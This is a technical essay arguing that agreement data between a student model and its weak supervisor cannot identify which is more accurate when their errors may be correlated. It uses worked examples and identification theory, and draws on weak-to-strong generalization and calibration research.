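# Whether a student has outperformed its supervisor cannot be read from agreement data when their errors may be correlated

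## The setting, the quantities and what identifiability means

Many machine-learning models learn from labels that are partly wrong. A person or program, the supervisor W, labels a set of cases (this review is positive, this code is safe to run), and a model, the student S, trains on those labels. A student that reproduced its supervisor perfectly would be right and wrong on exactly the same cases. In practice, students usually disagree with some of the labels, and each disagreement may correct one of the supervisor's mistakes or introduce a new one.

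Anyone who has the correct answers can check whether the student outperforms its supervisor by counting how often each is right. When nobody has them, we can still see how often the two agree, and on which cases. Whether this can show that the student has overtaken its supervisor depends on what we assume about how their errors are related.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this setting prominent in AI safety research. They worked at OpenAI and wanted a stand-in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves, so they had a small language model supervise a large one. For each language task they split the training data in half. On the first half they fine-tuned the small model (trained it further from an already trained state) with true labels, which gave them a competent but fallible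 supervisor. The small model then labelled the second half, and the large model trained on those labels. In a separate run the large model trained on true labels, to show how well it could do. The researchers scored all three models against the true labels of a test set and reported the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − supervisor's accuracy)

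A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. On 22 language tasks, each converted to a choice between two answers, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's level supplied its labels. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

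Every accuracy in that formula needs true labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these labels will be missing for tasks that superhuman models solve but people cannot evaluate. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which they suppose nobody can judge well enough to label "safe" or "unsafe". They list whether one can reliably estimate a model's error without any labels among the open problems at the end of the paper.

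Later work has also kept the true labels for scoring. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train the student. They removed the labels from the agents' workspace and scored the results on a remote server. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23; the agents reached 0.97 within five days. We know about this large improvement because the server had the true labels. Wen and colleagues call such problems "outcome-gradable" and distinguish them from the broader class of problems where no comparable score exists.

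### The quantities, in one table

The example below uses invented counts for 1,000 cases of a task with two possible answers, yes and no. The number of cases in each cell is observable, but the numbers in brackets depend on the true label, Y, which nobody observes.

| | Supervisor answers yes | Supervisor answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers yes | 400 (Y is yes in 350) | 100 (Y is yes in 70) |
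| Student answers no | 100 (Y is yes in 50) | 400 (Y is yes in 30) |

The disagreement rate, D, is the share of cases on which the two give different answers. Here it is 200 in 1,000, or 0.20, and the visible totals suffice to compute it. The other quantities need the brackets:

- The error rates e_S and e_W are the shares of cases on which the student and the supervisor are wrong. The student is wrong on 160 cases and the supervisor on 200, so e_S = 0.16 and e_W = 0.20.
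- Relative accuracy is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, which equals e_W − e_S. It is 0.04 here, in the student's favour.
- The joint error rate, e_SW, is the share of cases on which both are wrong. They share 50 errors where both answer yes and 30 where both answer no, so e_SW = 0.08.
- The success rate on disagreements, q, is the share of disagreements on which the student is the one that is right. That happens in 120 of the 200, so q = 0.6.
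- The error covariance is the joint error rate minus the product of the two error rates, e_SW − e_S·e_W. It is zero when the errors are independent. Independent errors at these rates would coincide on 32 cases in 1,000; in the table they coincide on 80, and the covariance is 0.048.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) calls the student's remaining error on the supervisor's labels after training the misfit. The paper measures it as the average squared difference between the student's numerical predictions and the supervisor's, which requires no true labels. If we code yes as 1 and no as 0, the squared difference is 1 where the two disagree and 0 elsewhere, so for yes/no answers the misfit over the whole population of cases equals D.

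With only two possible answers, student and supervisor disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. The student is wrong alone on a share e_S − e_SW of the cases, and the supervisor is wrong alone on a share e_W − e_SW. Adding the two gives

D = e_S + e_W − 2e_SW

and the table obeys it: 0.16 + 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.20. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive the same relation for any two classifiers, written in terms of the agreement rate 1 − D. Its appeal is that it ties something easy to measure to things that are hard to measure. But for two predictors it is one equation in three unknowns, which leaves room for worlds with the same D in which the student wins, loses or draws.

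Subtracting the two shares instead of adding them gives the relative accuracy. The supervisor is wrong alone on a share qD of all cases and the student on (1 − q)D, so

e_W − e_S = (2q − 1)D

The joint error rate has dropped out, so cases on which the student and supervisor agree do not affect which of them is better, even if both are wrong. Those cases still matter a great deal for how good each one is. The student is ahead exactly when q, the share of disagreements on which it is right, is more than half, and the visible totals do not determine q.

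Both equations depend on each question having only two possible answers. In a chess puzzle, the student and supervisor can propose different moves that are both bad, so D also includes the share of cases where this happens.

### What unlimited data would settle

A sample of 1,000 cases gives D only approximately. If the true disagreement rate is 0.20, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.3 percentage points; with 100,000 cases it falls to about 0.13. This is an estimation problem, and more cases solve it. Identification is about whether we could tell if the student is better even with an infinite supply of unlabelled cases, so that the share in every cell of the table was certain. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, describes the question roughly as whether we would know the quantity we are after if we knew the population from which the data come. This question logically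 precedes estimation. If the answer is no, no procedure can be guaranteed to close in on the truth as data accumulate.

The term "identifiability" goes back to Koopmans (1949), *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*. The paper's opening example is a market for a single good, where an economist observes a price and a quantity in each period. Each observation is the point where a demand line and a supply line cross, and both lines shift between periods for reasons the economist does not see. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the result as the demand equation. He makes a false supply equation in a similar way. Every observation that satisfies the true pair of equations also satisfies the false pair, so as long as the false slopes have plausible signs, no number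 of observations can reveal the deception.

An added assumption can make the demand line identifiable. Suppose that rainfall shifts supply, does not appear in the demand equation, and is independent of the unseen shifts in both lines. Any mixture of the two equations would then contain rainfall, so it could not be mistaken for the demand equation, and the true demand line could be recovered from enough data. The supply line would still not be identifiable, and if rainfall in fact had no effect on supply, the demand line would not be either.

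The true and false pairs of lines are observationally equivalent because they produce exactly the same observable data, even though they differ in what the economist wants to know. For a student and its supervisor, a world is an assignment of true labels to the cases. Two worlds are observationally equivalent if their true labels differ but everything observable is the same.

Data that do not determine a quantity exactly can still narrow it to a range. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, illustrates this with a survey of people who are homeless on a given date. Interviewers return six months later to find out who now has a home, but they can locate only some of the original group. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that they find 80% of the people and that half of those, or 40% of the whole group, have a home. Anywhere from none to all of the missing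 20% might also have a home, so the share with a home is at least 40% and at most 60%.

That interval is the identified set: all values of the quantity compatible with the observable data and the stated assumptions. Its ends are sharp bounds, meaning that nobody can tighten them without a further assumption, because for each end there is a possible world that attains it and would have produced the very same interviews. The statement "between 30% and 70%" would be true as well, but not sharp; Molinari calls a set like that an outer region. In symbols, let γ describe a world completely, let P_γ be the distribution of observable data that this world produces, and let θ(γ) be the value of the quantity of interest in it. If the data have distribution P, the sharp identified set is

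{θ(γ) : P_γ = P}

where γ ranges over all the worlds that the assumptions allow. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) gives the definition in essentially this form.

Interviewing ten times as many people would not narrow the interval, since about ten times as many would go missing. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, points out that the interval's width equals the share of missing outcomes at any sample size. Assuming that the people who disappeared resemble those the interviewers found narrows the interval to a single value, 50%. But somebody who moved into a flat in another town may well be harder to trace than somebody at the same shelter, and then the 50% figure would be wrong. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

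The homelessness survey is missing a fifth of its outcomes, but the comparison between student and supervisor is missing all of its true labels. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove how much this can matter for numerical predictions scored by mean squared error. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, supervisors and students, which differ only in the hidden target. In one world, a particular supervisor's student has an error 1 unit higher than the supervisor's, and in the other its error is 3 units lower. Any procedure that works without true labels, however much unlabelled data it uses, will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds about whether the student's error is higher or lower.

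### Two meanings of "independent errors"

Two different independence assumptions are easy to confuse. When Platanios and colleagues treat errors as independent, they mean independent over all cases together, so e_SW = e_S·e_W and the error covariance is zero. Some of the earlier methods they review instead assume conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is known, one predictor's answer gives no further information about the other's. With two possible answers, this means that errors are independent among the cases whose true answer is yes, and separately among those whose true answer is no.

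Independence within each class does not imply independence over all cases, nor the reverse. Suppose half of all cases are truly yes and half are truly no. The student and supervisor each err on 30% of the yes cases and 10% of the no cases, and their errors are independent within each class. Each has an overall error rate of 0.20, so independence over all cases would require a joint error rate of 0.04. The actual joint error rate is 0.05, the average of 0.09 and 0.01. The errors are correlated overall only because the same class is harder for both.

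The general relation is a standard decomposition of covariance. Let π be the share of cases that are truly yes, c₁ and c₀ the error covariances within the true-yes and true-no classes, s₁ and s₀ the student's error rates in those classes, and w₁ and w₀ the supervisor's. Then

error covariance = πc₁ + (1 − π)c₀ + π(1 − π)(s₁ − s₀)(w₁ − w₀)

The example isolates the last term, which is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.01. This term is zero if either predictor has the same error rate in both classes, and the overall covariance is then the average of the within-class covariances. This holds in the table of 1,000 cases, where the student errs on 16% of each class and the supervisor on 20% of each. The within-class covariances there are 0.028 and 0.068, which average to the overall 0.048.

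Under that condition, conditional independence guarantees uncorrelated errors overall. The converse can fail, because a positive covariance in one class can cancel a negative one in the other. The two assumptions are equivalent only if the last term is zero and no such cancellation occurs, for instance because neither class has a negative covariance. Positive covariance within a class is the natural concern for a student that learned from its supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues warn that the student may also learn the supervisor's mistakes where they follow a pattern that is easy to learn.

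## Three worlds with the same agreement data and different winners

A student that corrects its supervisor's mistakes can leave exactly the same record of answers as one that copies them and adds its own. We can measure D, the share of cases where the two disagree, but not q, the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. The student's accuracy minus the supervisor's is D(2q − 1), so we can't determine it without q. If the two disagree on 20% of cases, the student could be anywhere from 20 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor to 20 points less accurate.

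### Only the disagreements need true labels

Since agreements cancel out of the relative accuracy, a comparison needs true labels only where the two differ. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, write this out as a formula. Let a be the number of cases where the student answers yes and the supervisor no, and b the number where it is the other way round. Let u and v be the numbers of truly-yes cases in those two groups. Over n cases,

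relative accuracy = [2(u − v) + b − a] / n

In the earlier table of 1,000 cases, a and b are both 100, u is 70 and v is 50. The formula again gives 40/1,000, or 0.04, without using the true labels of the 800 agreed cases.

Statisticians use the same cancellation when they have true labels. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same cases, uses only the cases that one classifier got right and the other got wrong. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* applies the test to SAFE–AI, a system that searches medical records for events such as delays and overdoses. SAFE–AI identified 34 delay cases that a plain language model missed, and the plain model identified none that SAFE–AI missed. Those two counts are enough to tell which was more accurate on those records, however many cases both got right.

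The cancellation can also save expert time. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, compare a new algorithm with one whose performance they already know, and ask people to judge only the cases where the two differ. In their simulations, this cut the number of human judgements by more than 90%. But somebody still has to judge the disagreements, and nobody can supply q if they concern the safety of a program that no person can follow.

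All this holds for accuracy but can fail for other scores, such as F1, which combines the share of a classifier's yes answers that are correct with the share of truly-yes cases that it finds. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues consider two classifiers that disagree on three of ten cases. The first answers yes on all three and the second answers no, and only one of the three is truly yes. Both answer yes on three other cases and no on the remaining four. The second classifier is more accurate by one case in ten, whatever the true labels of the agreed cases are. If four of the ten cases are truly yes, three of those four are among the agreed cases. If both classifiers answered yes on those three, the second also has the higher F1, 6/7 against 4/5. If both answered no on them, the first has the higher F1, 1/5 against 0.

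Confidence can matter in a similar way. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) scores classifiers by taking their answers in order of confidence, most confident first, and counting early errors more heavily than late ones. A shared error therefore counts more against whichever classifier was more confident in it. In 108 comparisons across nine datasets, true labels for the items on which the classifiers disagreed were always enough to determine which was more accurate, but never enough to determine which did better on this score.

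### Worlds A, B and C

Take a yes/no task on which half of the cases are truly yes. Suppose, generously, that we also know the supervisor's error rate to be 0.3. The student and supervisor both answer yes on 0.4 of the cases and both answer no on another 0.4. On 0.1 only the student answers yes, and on the last 0.1 only the supervisor does, so D = 0.2. At least three different worlds fit this description:

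- In world A, the student corrects 0.2 of the supervisor's 0.3 errors, keeps the other 0.1 and makes no new ones. Its error rate is 0.1.
- In world B, the student copies all 0.3 and adds 0.2 of its own. Its error rate is 0.5.
- In world C, it corrects 0.1 and adds 0.1, and its error rate is 0.3, the same as the supervisor's.

The next table splits each observable cell by the true label. The first number in each pair is the share of all cases that are in that cell and truly yes, and the second is the share that are in that cell and truly no.

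| Student, supervisor | Observed share | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.4 | 0.35 + 0.05 | 0.25 + 0.15 | 0.30 + 0.10 |
| no, no | 0.4 | 0.05 + 0.35 | 0.15 + 0.25 | 0.10 + 0.30 |
| yes, no | 0.1 | 0.10 + 0 | 0 + 0.10 | 0.05 + 0.05 |
| no, yes | 0.1 | 0 + 0.10 | 0.10 + 0 | 0.05 + 0.05 |

Each pair adds up to the observed share. In every world, the truly-yes parts add up to 0.5 and the supervisor is wrong on 0.3. In world A, for example, the supervisor and student are both wrong on two lots of 0.05, and the supervisor alone is wrong on two lots of 0.10. The success rate q is 1 in world A, 0 in world B and 0.5 in world C.

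We can turn world A into world B in two steps without changing any answers. First, we reverse the true labels of all the disagreements. The student's 0.2 corrections become 0.2 new errors, but the supervisor's error rate falls to 0.1. To bring it back to 0.3, we take 0.2 of all cases from those that both got right, half of them truly yes and half truly no, and reverse their true labels, which turns them into shared errors.

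The student in world B is no more accurate than a coin flip, yet it agrees with its supervisor on 80% of cases, while a coin flip would agree on only half. It disagrees only where the supervisor is right, which would be a strange thing to learn. World A is also extreme, since its student never makes a new mistake. The same problem arises with less extreme students. A student that corrects the supervisor's errors on 0.14 of cases and adds new errors on 0.06 has an error rate of 0.22. If those two fractions are swapped, the error rate is 0.38, and both students fit the same four numbers.

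Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) give the closest published version of this construction for classifiers in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. In their example, human raters correctly label 90% of the truly positive cases and 90% of the truly negative ones. A perfect classifier then agrees with the labels 90% of the time. So does a classifier that reproduces every wrong label and disagrees with the labels on another 10% of cases, where they were right, but its true accuracy is 80%. Resnick and colleagues conclude that, without an assumption about how the two sets of errors are correlated, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. They add that knowing more about the raters' errors would not solve this problem. The same is true in the three worlds, where we know the supervisor's error rate exactly and still cannot tell whether the student or the supervisor is more accurate.

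Replacing the single imperfect labeller with the majority vote of several can still produce the wrong ranking. Resnick and colleagues construct two classifiers with true accuracies of 74% and 64%. The better one agrees with the majority vote of three raters 63.1% of the time, and the worse one 63.3%. Part of the better classifier's advantage lies in cases where the raters are barely better than chance, so being right there does little to raise its agreement with the vote. The worse classifier does better on cases where the raters are usually right. Scoring against one rater at a time does give the correct order, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

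### The errors are positively correlated in all three worlds

It is tempting to think that a student whose errors correlate with its supervisor's must have copied them, and so cannot have overtaken it. The three worlds show that this does not follow. The error correlation is the error covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two error indicators (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one):

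correlation = (e_SW − e_S·e_W) / √[e_S(1 − e_S)·e_W(1 − e_W)]

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's error rate, e_S | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Joint error rate, e_SW | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Error covariance | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Error correlation | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Relative accuracy | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The correlation between the student's and supervisor's errors must be positive, whichever of them is more accurate. If the errors were independent, the disagreement rate would be e_S + 0.3 − 0.6e_S = 0.3 + 0.4e_S, which is at least 0.3 even for a perfect student, but the actual rate is only 0.2. The two agree on 80% of cases although the supervisor is right on only 70%, so even the best possible student must share the supervisor's errors on at least 10% of cases.

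Knowing the exact covariance would be enough to solve for the student's error rate, because with e_W = 0.3 and D = 0.2 the covariance equals 0.05 + 0.2e_S. But computing it requires true labels, and a rough estimate from another task may not be precise enough. Worlds A and C have correlations of 0.51 and 0.52, yet the student makes a third as many errors as its supervisor in A and just as many in C.

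Even if we assumed the errors were uncorrelated, we still could not tell which one is more accurate. Suppose we no longer know the supervisor's error rate, but we assume that the errors are conditionally independent given the true label and that each party is equally error-prone on truly-yes and truly-no cases. A student that errs on 5% of cases and a supervisor that errs on 16.7% would then produce the same four numbers as a pair with those rates swapped. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states that two annotators' answers do not in general identify their error rates, even if the annotators err independently given the true label.

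In the example, swapping the names "student" and "supervisor" leaves the table unchanged, because each is the only one to answer yes on 0.1 of the cases. If an assumption treats the two alike and allows one world, it must also allow the same world with the two swapped, so it could at most establish a tie.

### The mirror world

A more drastic change is to reverse every true label and leave all the answers as they are. This swaps right and wrong answers, so each error rate e becomes 1 − e, and q becomes 1 − q. Applied to world A, the reversal makes the student wrong on 0.9 of the cases and the supervisor wrong on 0.7. The student goes from winning by 0.2 to losing by 0.2, although the four observable shares have not changed.

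The two are now wrong together on 0.7 of the cases, so the covariance is still 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.07, as in world A. Without the supervisor's error rate, even knowing the covariance exactly would not distinguish a world from its mirror image. Knowing how common each true answer is would not always help either. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) notes in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* that voting frequencies consistent with a share P of truly-yes cases are always consistent with a share 1 − P too, and the two shares are equal when the classes are balanced.

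Platanios and colleagues rule out the mirror world by assuming that every classifier is better than chance, which they define as an error rate below 0.5. Here we need to assume this only of the supervisor, because its error rate in the mirror image of world A is 0.7. The assumption is usually reasonable, but it might fail on questions chosen because they mislead people, such as questions about programs with deliberately disguised flaws.

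But a student can be better than chance overall and worse than chance on the disagreements. If we apply the condition to the student as well, it rules out world B, where the student's error rate is exactly 0.5. It does not rule out a student that corrects the supervisor on 0.02 of all examples and adds new errors on 0.18. That student's error rate is 0.46, which is better than chance, but it is right on only a tenth of the disagreements.

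### The argument, premise by premise

1. The data are the shares of cases in the four cells of the agreement table. We know them exactly, as if from an unlimited sample, and they include no true labels.
2. Each case has one true label, yes or no. One party is therefore right on each disagreement, and the relative accuracy is D(2q − 1).
3. The true labels are unrestricted, meaning that no assumption connects them with the recorded answers. Every assignment of yes and no to the cases is then a possible world, and q can take any value from 0 to 1.
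4. A procedure that uses only these data receives the same input in worlds A and B, so it gives the same verdict in both. If it involves chance, it gives each verdict with the same probability in both.

Any procedure that correctly picks the student in world A therefore also picks the student in world B, where the supervisor is better. Tossing a coin doesn't solve this, because the procedure's chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Li and Cai prove the same for squared error.

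The third premise is the most obvious one to dispute, since nobody would train on a supervisor whose answers were unrelated to the truth. But worlds A, B and C already assume that the supervisor is right on 70% of the cases, and equally often on truly-yes and truly-no ones. These assumptions don't restrict q, because the supervisor's remaining errors can always be among the cases where the student agrees with it. Knowing the supervisor's error rate does confine the student's to within D of it, here between 0.1 and 0.5, but that range includes error rates both below and above the supervisor's.

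Corrada-Emmanuel's equations show where the freedom comes from. They express each observable cell through the true classes. With the share of truly-yes cases (π), the error rates (s and w) and the within-class covariances (c) written as before, the share of cases on which both answer yes is

π[(1 − s₁)(1 − w₁) + c₁] + (1 − π)[s₀w₀ + c₀]

and the other three cells have similar formulas. In world A this is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.07) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.07), which comes to 0.35 + 0.05. In world B it is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.15) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.15), or 0.25 + 0.15. The student's higher error rate and the larger covariance offset each other exactly. A student that makes more errors can agree with its supervisor just as often, provided that enough of those errors are shared.

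Adding more labelers would not alone restrict the true labels. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) consider any number of AI agents whose answers depend on a case only through a shared representation. They prove that the pattern of answers is the same however that representation relates to the truth, so no statistic of the answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one. In their example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts would accept 120 of those 200. The reviewers' choices alone would fit equally well if the experts accepted all 200 or none, unless the reviewers' errors are independent given whether a paper is acceptable.

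Worlds A and B need not be equally likely. Someone who thinks that students rarely abandon a correct label and often abandon an incorrect one has a reason to favour A. But this belief about how students learn is an assumption about q, and the four shares don't support it because they would be the same in either world.

### More than two answers

Once a question has three or more possible answers, the two parties can disagree and both be wrong. Let r be the share of disagreements on which the supervisor is the one that is right. With two answers r is 1 − q. In general q and r may add up to less than 1, and

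relative accuracy = (q − r)D

Agreements still don't affect the difference in accuracy, and neither do disagreements on which both are wrong. But the student no longer needs to be right on more than half of the disagreements to be ahead. If the student is right on 40% of them, the supervisor on 25%, and neither on the rest, the student is ahead by 0.15D. On yes/no questions, the supervisor would be right on the other 60%, so the student would be behind.

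The link between disagreement and error rates also loosens. If m is the share of all cases on which both are wrong with different answers, then

D = e_S + e_W − 2e_SW + m

which adds another unknown. A disagreement rate of 0.2 could even come entirely from cases that neither got right, and the two would then be equally accurate. Tasks with several acceptable answers allow the opposite as well: two programs can give different outputs that are both fine. Those cases cancel too, as long as q and r count only the disagreements on which one party alone is right.

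With more than two answers, a true label can change to any of several others, so there is no single mirror world. Suppose there are three answers, and that the student is wrong on 0.1 of the cases and the supervisor on 0.3, each spreading its errors evenly over the two wrong answers. Now change every true label from the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The student is then right on 0.05 of the cases and the supervisor on 0.15, so their ranking is reversed. Both are well below the one in three that guessing would achieve, so assuming that they beat chance would again exclude this world.

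*A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* provides a real case. It tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro on 321 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. The models gave the same answer to 257 questions. Of these shared answers, 244 were right and 13 were wrong. These counts only narrow each model's score to between 244 and 308, or between 76% and 96%. Which model did better depended on the other 64 questions, and the answer key was needed to see that the errors there were often o1 pro's.

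## Why more data and richer statistics leave the question open

The four shares in the agreement table leave out the cases themselves, the student's confidence in its answers, and how those answers changed during training. Each of these could help determine whether the student has outperformed its supervisor, but only with an assumption about how it relates to the true labels.

### More cases, and the cases themselves

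Collecting more cases makes the estimate of D more precise but does not help estimate q. The same limit appears in *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), which bounds a network's error by the error of a surrogate network plus the rate at which the two disagree. Unlabelled data can certify the disagreement rate, but the bound on the surrogate's error needs another source. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) acknowledges that such bounds are only as good as the guarantee for the surrogate. If the supervisor is the surrogate, we cannot learn its error by collecting more unlabelled cases.

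Looking at the inputs seems more promising. If student and supervisor disagree about a film review, we can read the review. But reading it helps only because we already know something about how a review's words relate to its true label. Without such knowledge the inputs don't settle anything, and the proof is short:

1. Let O be everything on record for a case: the input, both answers, and whatever else we can measure without the true label. Suppose we know its distribution P(O) exactly.
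2. Choose any rule r(O) that gives, for each possible record, the probability that the true answer is yes. If the record fixes the true answer, r is always 0 or 1.
3. Draw a record from P and then a true label according to r. This defines a complete world. If we ignore its true labels, what remains is P(O) again, whichever rule we chose.

Every rule therefore produces a world that fits the data perfectly, and the student can still be anywhere from D ahead of the supervisor to D behind, as in worlds A, B and C. Any method for deciding without true labels whether the student is ahead must exclude some of these rules, explicitly or implicitly.

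Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a closely related result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They study a classifier that moves from a population with labelled data to one without. If the classifier can be any classifier, its accuracy in the new population is identifiable exactly when the assumptions determine the rule for the true label given the input. In general, then, finding the accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier. A weaker assumption would be enough to compare one particular student and supervisor, because the comparison depends only on the rule's average over the inputs where they disagree.

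Even with true labels for a related population, an assumption is still needed. In an invented example, half the patients at one hospital have an illness, and a symptom appears in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. At a second hospital, where nobody has been diagnosed yet, 74% of patients have the symptom. One classifier answers "ill" whenever the symptom is present, and another answers "ill" for everybody. If 80% of patients with the symptom and 20% of those without it are ill, as at the first hospital, the first classifier is right on 80% of the new patients and the second on 64%. If instead the illness is more common at the second hospital, but the symptom still appears in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, then 90% of the new patients are ill. The first classifier is still right on 80% of them, but the second is now right on 90%. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair of assumptions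 to show that no single method can be right under both.

Training more students doesn't help either. Li and Cai allow a procedure to train as many candidate students as it likes on the unlabelled data, and their two worlds remain indistinguishable. They also show how little is missing. For numerical predictions scored by squared error, with f the true target and the averages taken over all cases,

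supervisor's error − student's error = average of W² − average of S² − 2 × average of f(W − S)

We can compute the first two averages from the predictions. The third is a single unknown number with the same role as q for yes/no answers. Like q, it depends only on cases where the student and supervisor differ.

### Confidence scores

Many models attach a probability, or confidence, to each answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8. If the student is calibrated on the disagreements specifically, its average confidence there equals q, so we can find q without true labels.

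Suppose the student and supervisor disagree on 200 of 1,000 cases, and the student's confidence is 0.9 on 120 of those and 0.6 on the other 80, for an average of 0.78. If the student is calibrated on these cases, q is 0.78 and the student is ahead by 0.2 × 0.56, or about 11 percentage points. But a student that has copied many of the supervisor's mistakes, and is just as sure of its own new ones, could produce the same scores while being right on only 30% of the disagreements, which would put it 8 points behind. The scores are part of the record O, so the proof above covers them.

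Assuming that the student is calibrated on the disagreements also means assuming, before we look at any scores, that it does at least as well as the supervisor on them. With two possible answers, a model gives the one to which it assigns the higher probability, so its confidence is never below 0.5. A student that is calibrated on the disagreements must therefore be right on at least half of them. The same argument applies to the supervisor, so assuming that it is calibrated there would mean assuming that it does at least as well as the student. Both can be calibrated on the disagreements only if each is right on exactly half.

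A student can be calibrated over all cases and still be miscalibrated on the disagreements. Suppose a student has a confidence of 0.8 in every answer and is right on 740 of the 800 cases where it agrees with the supervisor and 60 of the 200 where it disagrees. It is right on 800 of the 1,000 cases, so its overall calibration is perfect, yet q is 0.3. This failure is plausible because disagreeing with a competent supervisor is itself a sign that the student may be wrong. Checking calibration on the disagreements requires knowing how often the student is right there, which is q itself. The supervisor's labels can't be used as the truth in this check, because by those labels the student is wrong on every disagreement.

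A language model's confidence should be read with caution. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models were consistently overconfident after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and much less so before it. They therefore adjust the post-trained model's confidence to match the original's, without true labels. For one version of Google's Gemma 3, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 23.7 to 8.6 percentage points on a broad exam benchmark, slightly better than a standard correction that used labels. But the method depends on discarding every question on which the two models disagree, because the original's confidence there concerns a different answer, and matching it made the post-trained model underconfident.

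A comparison between two models depends on the questions where they disagree, and there can be many of these. *SupportCal* (2026) reports median disagreement rates between original and post-trained models of 29% on a set of medical questions and 47% on a set of mathematical ones. Restoring about half of the discarded questions improved calibration, but restoring all of them with equal weight made it worse again. With unequal weights, calibration kept improving as questions were restored, up to the full set. These gains are in calibration over the whole test set, whereas comparing two models requires good calibration on the disagreements alone.

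Confidence can still be useful in practice. Garg and colleagues use labelled data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy. They then predict that the classifier's accuracy on new data will equal the share of new cases above that threshold. Their predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but their own proof shows that this method must also fail for some changes between the old data and the new.

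### Two training runs of the same network

How often a model disagrees with a second copy of itself can also carry information about its error rate. In 2004, Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, worked out what two models can reveal if the same algorithm trains them on independent samples. For a yes/no case x, let e(x) be the probability that a newly trained model gets it wrong. Two independent models disagree on x with probability 2e(x)(1 − e(x)), because either of them may be the one that errs. Averaging over cases gives a lower bound on the error rate e in terms of the disagreement rate d between the two models:

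e ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

If the models disagree on 32% of cases, their error rate is at least 20%. The matching upper bound of 80% is rarely useful. Madani and colleagues point out that an algorithm that always gives the same answer never disagrees with itself, however often it is wrong.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found a much stronger result for image classifiers, which disagreed with each other about as often as they were wrong. They trained pairs of networks on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of new photographs and disagreed on 30.7%. When the networks also had separate training data, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%. Disagreement could have been anywhere between zero and twice the error rate, so this near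 equality needs explaining.

Their explanation is calibration, this time of the whole population of possible runs. On yes/no cases where 80% of runs answer yes, two random runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If the population is calibrated, the correct answer is yes in 80% of these cases. A random run is wrong on 20% of the cases where the answer is yes and 80% of the cases where it is no, so its error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The two rates match at every other level of support too, so overall disagreement equals overall error. But if yes were correct in only half of the cases with 80% support, the runs would be wrong on 50% of them and still disagree on 32%.

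Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that the theorem has a much shorter proof and argued that using it to estimate error is circular. The disagreement rate is the error rate that the population of runs would have if its own probabilities were correct. Checking whether they are correct requires labels for the same data, and anyone with those labels could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this in their list of caveats. Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse where the networks disagreed more, even on new photographs of the same kind. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration theory doesn't explain.

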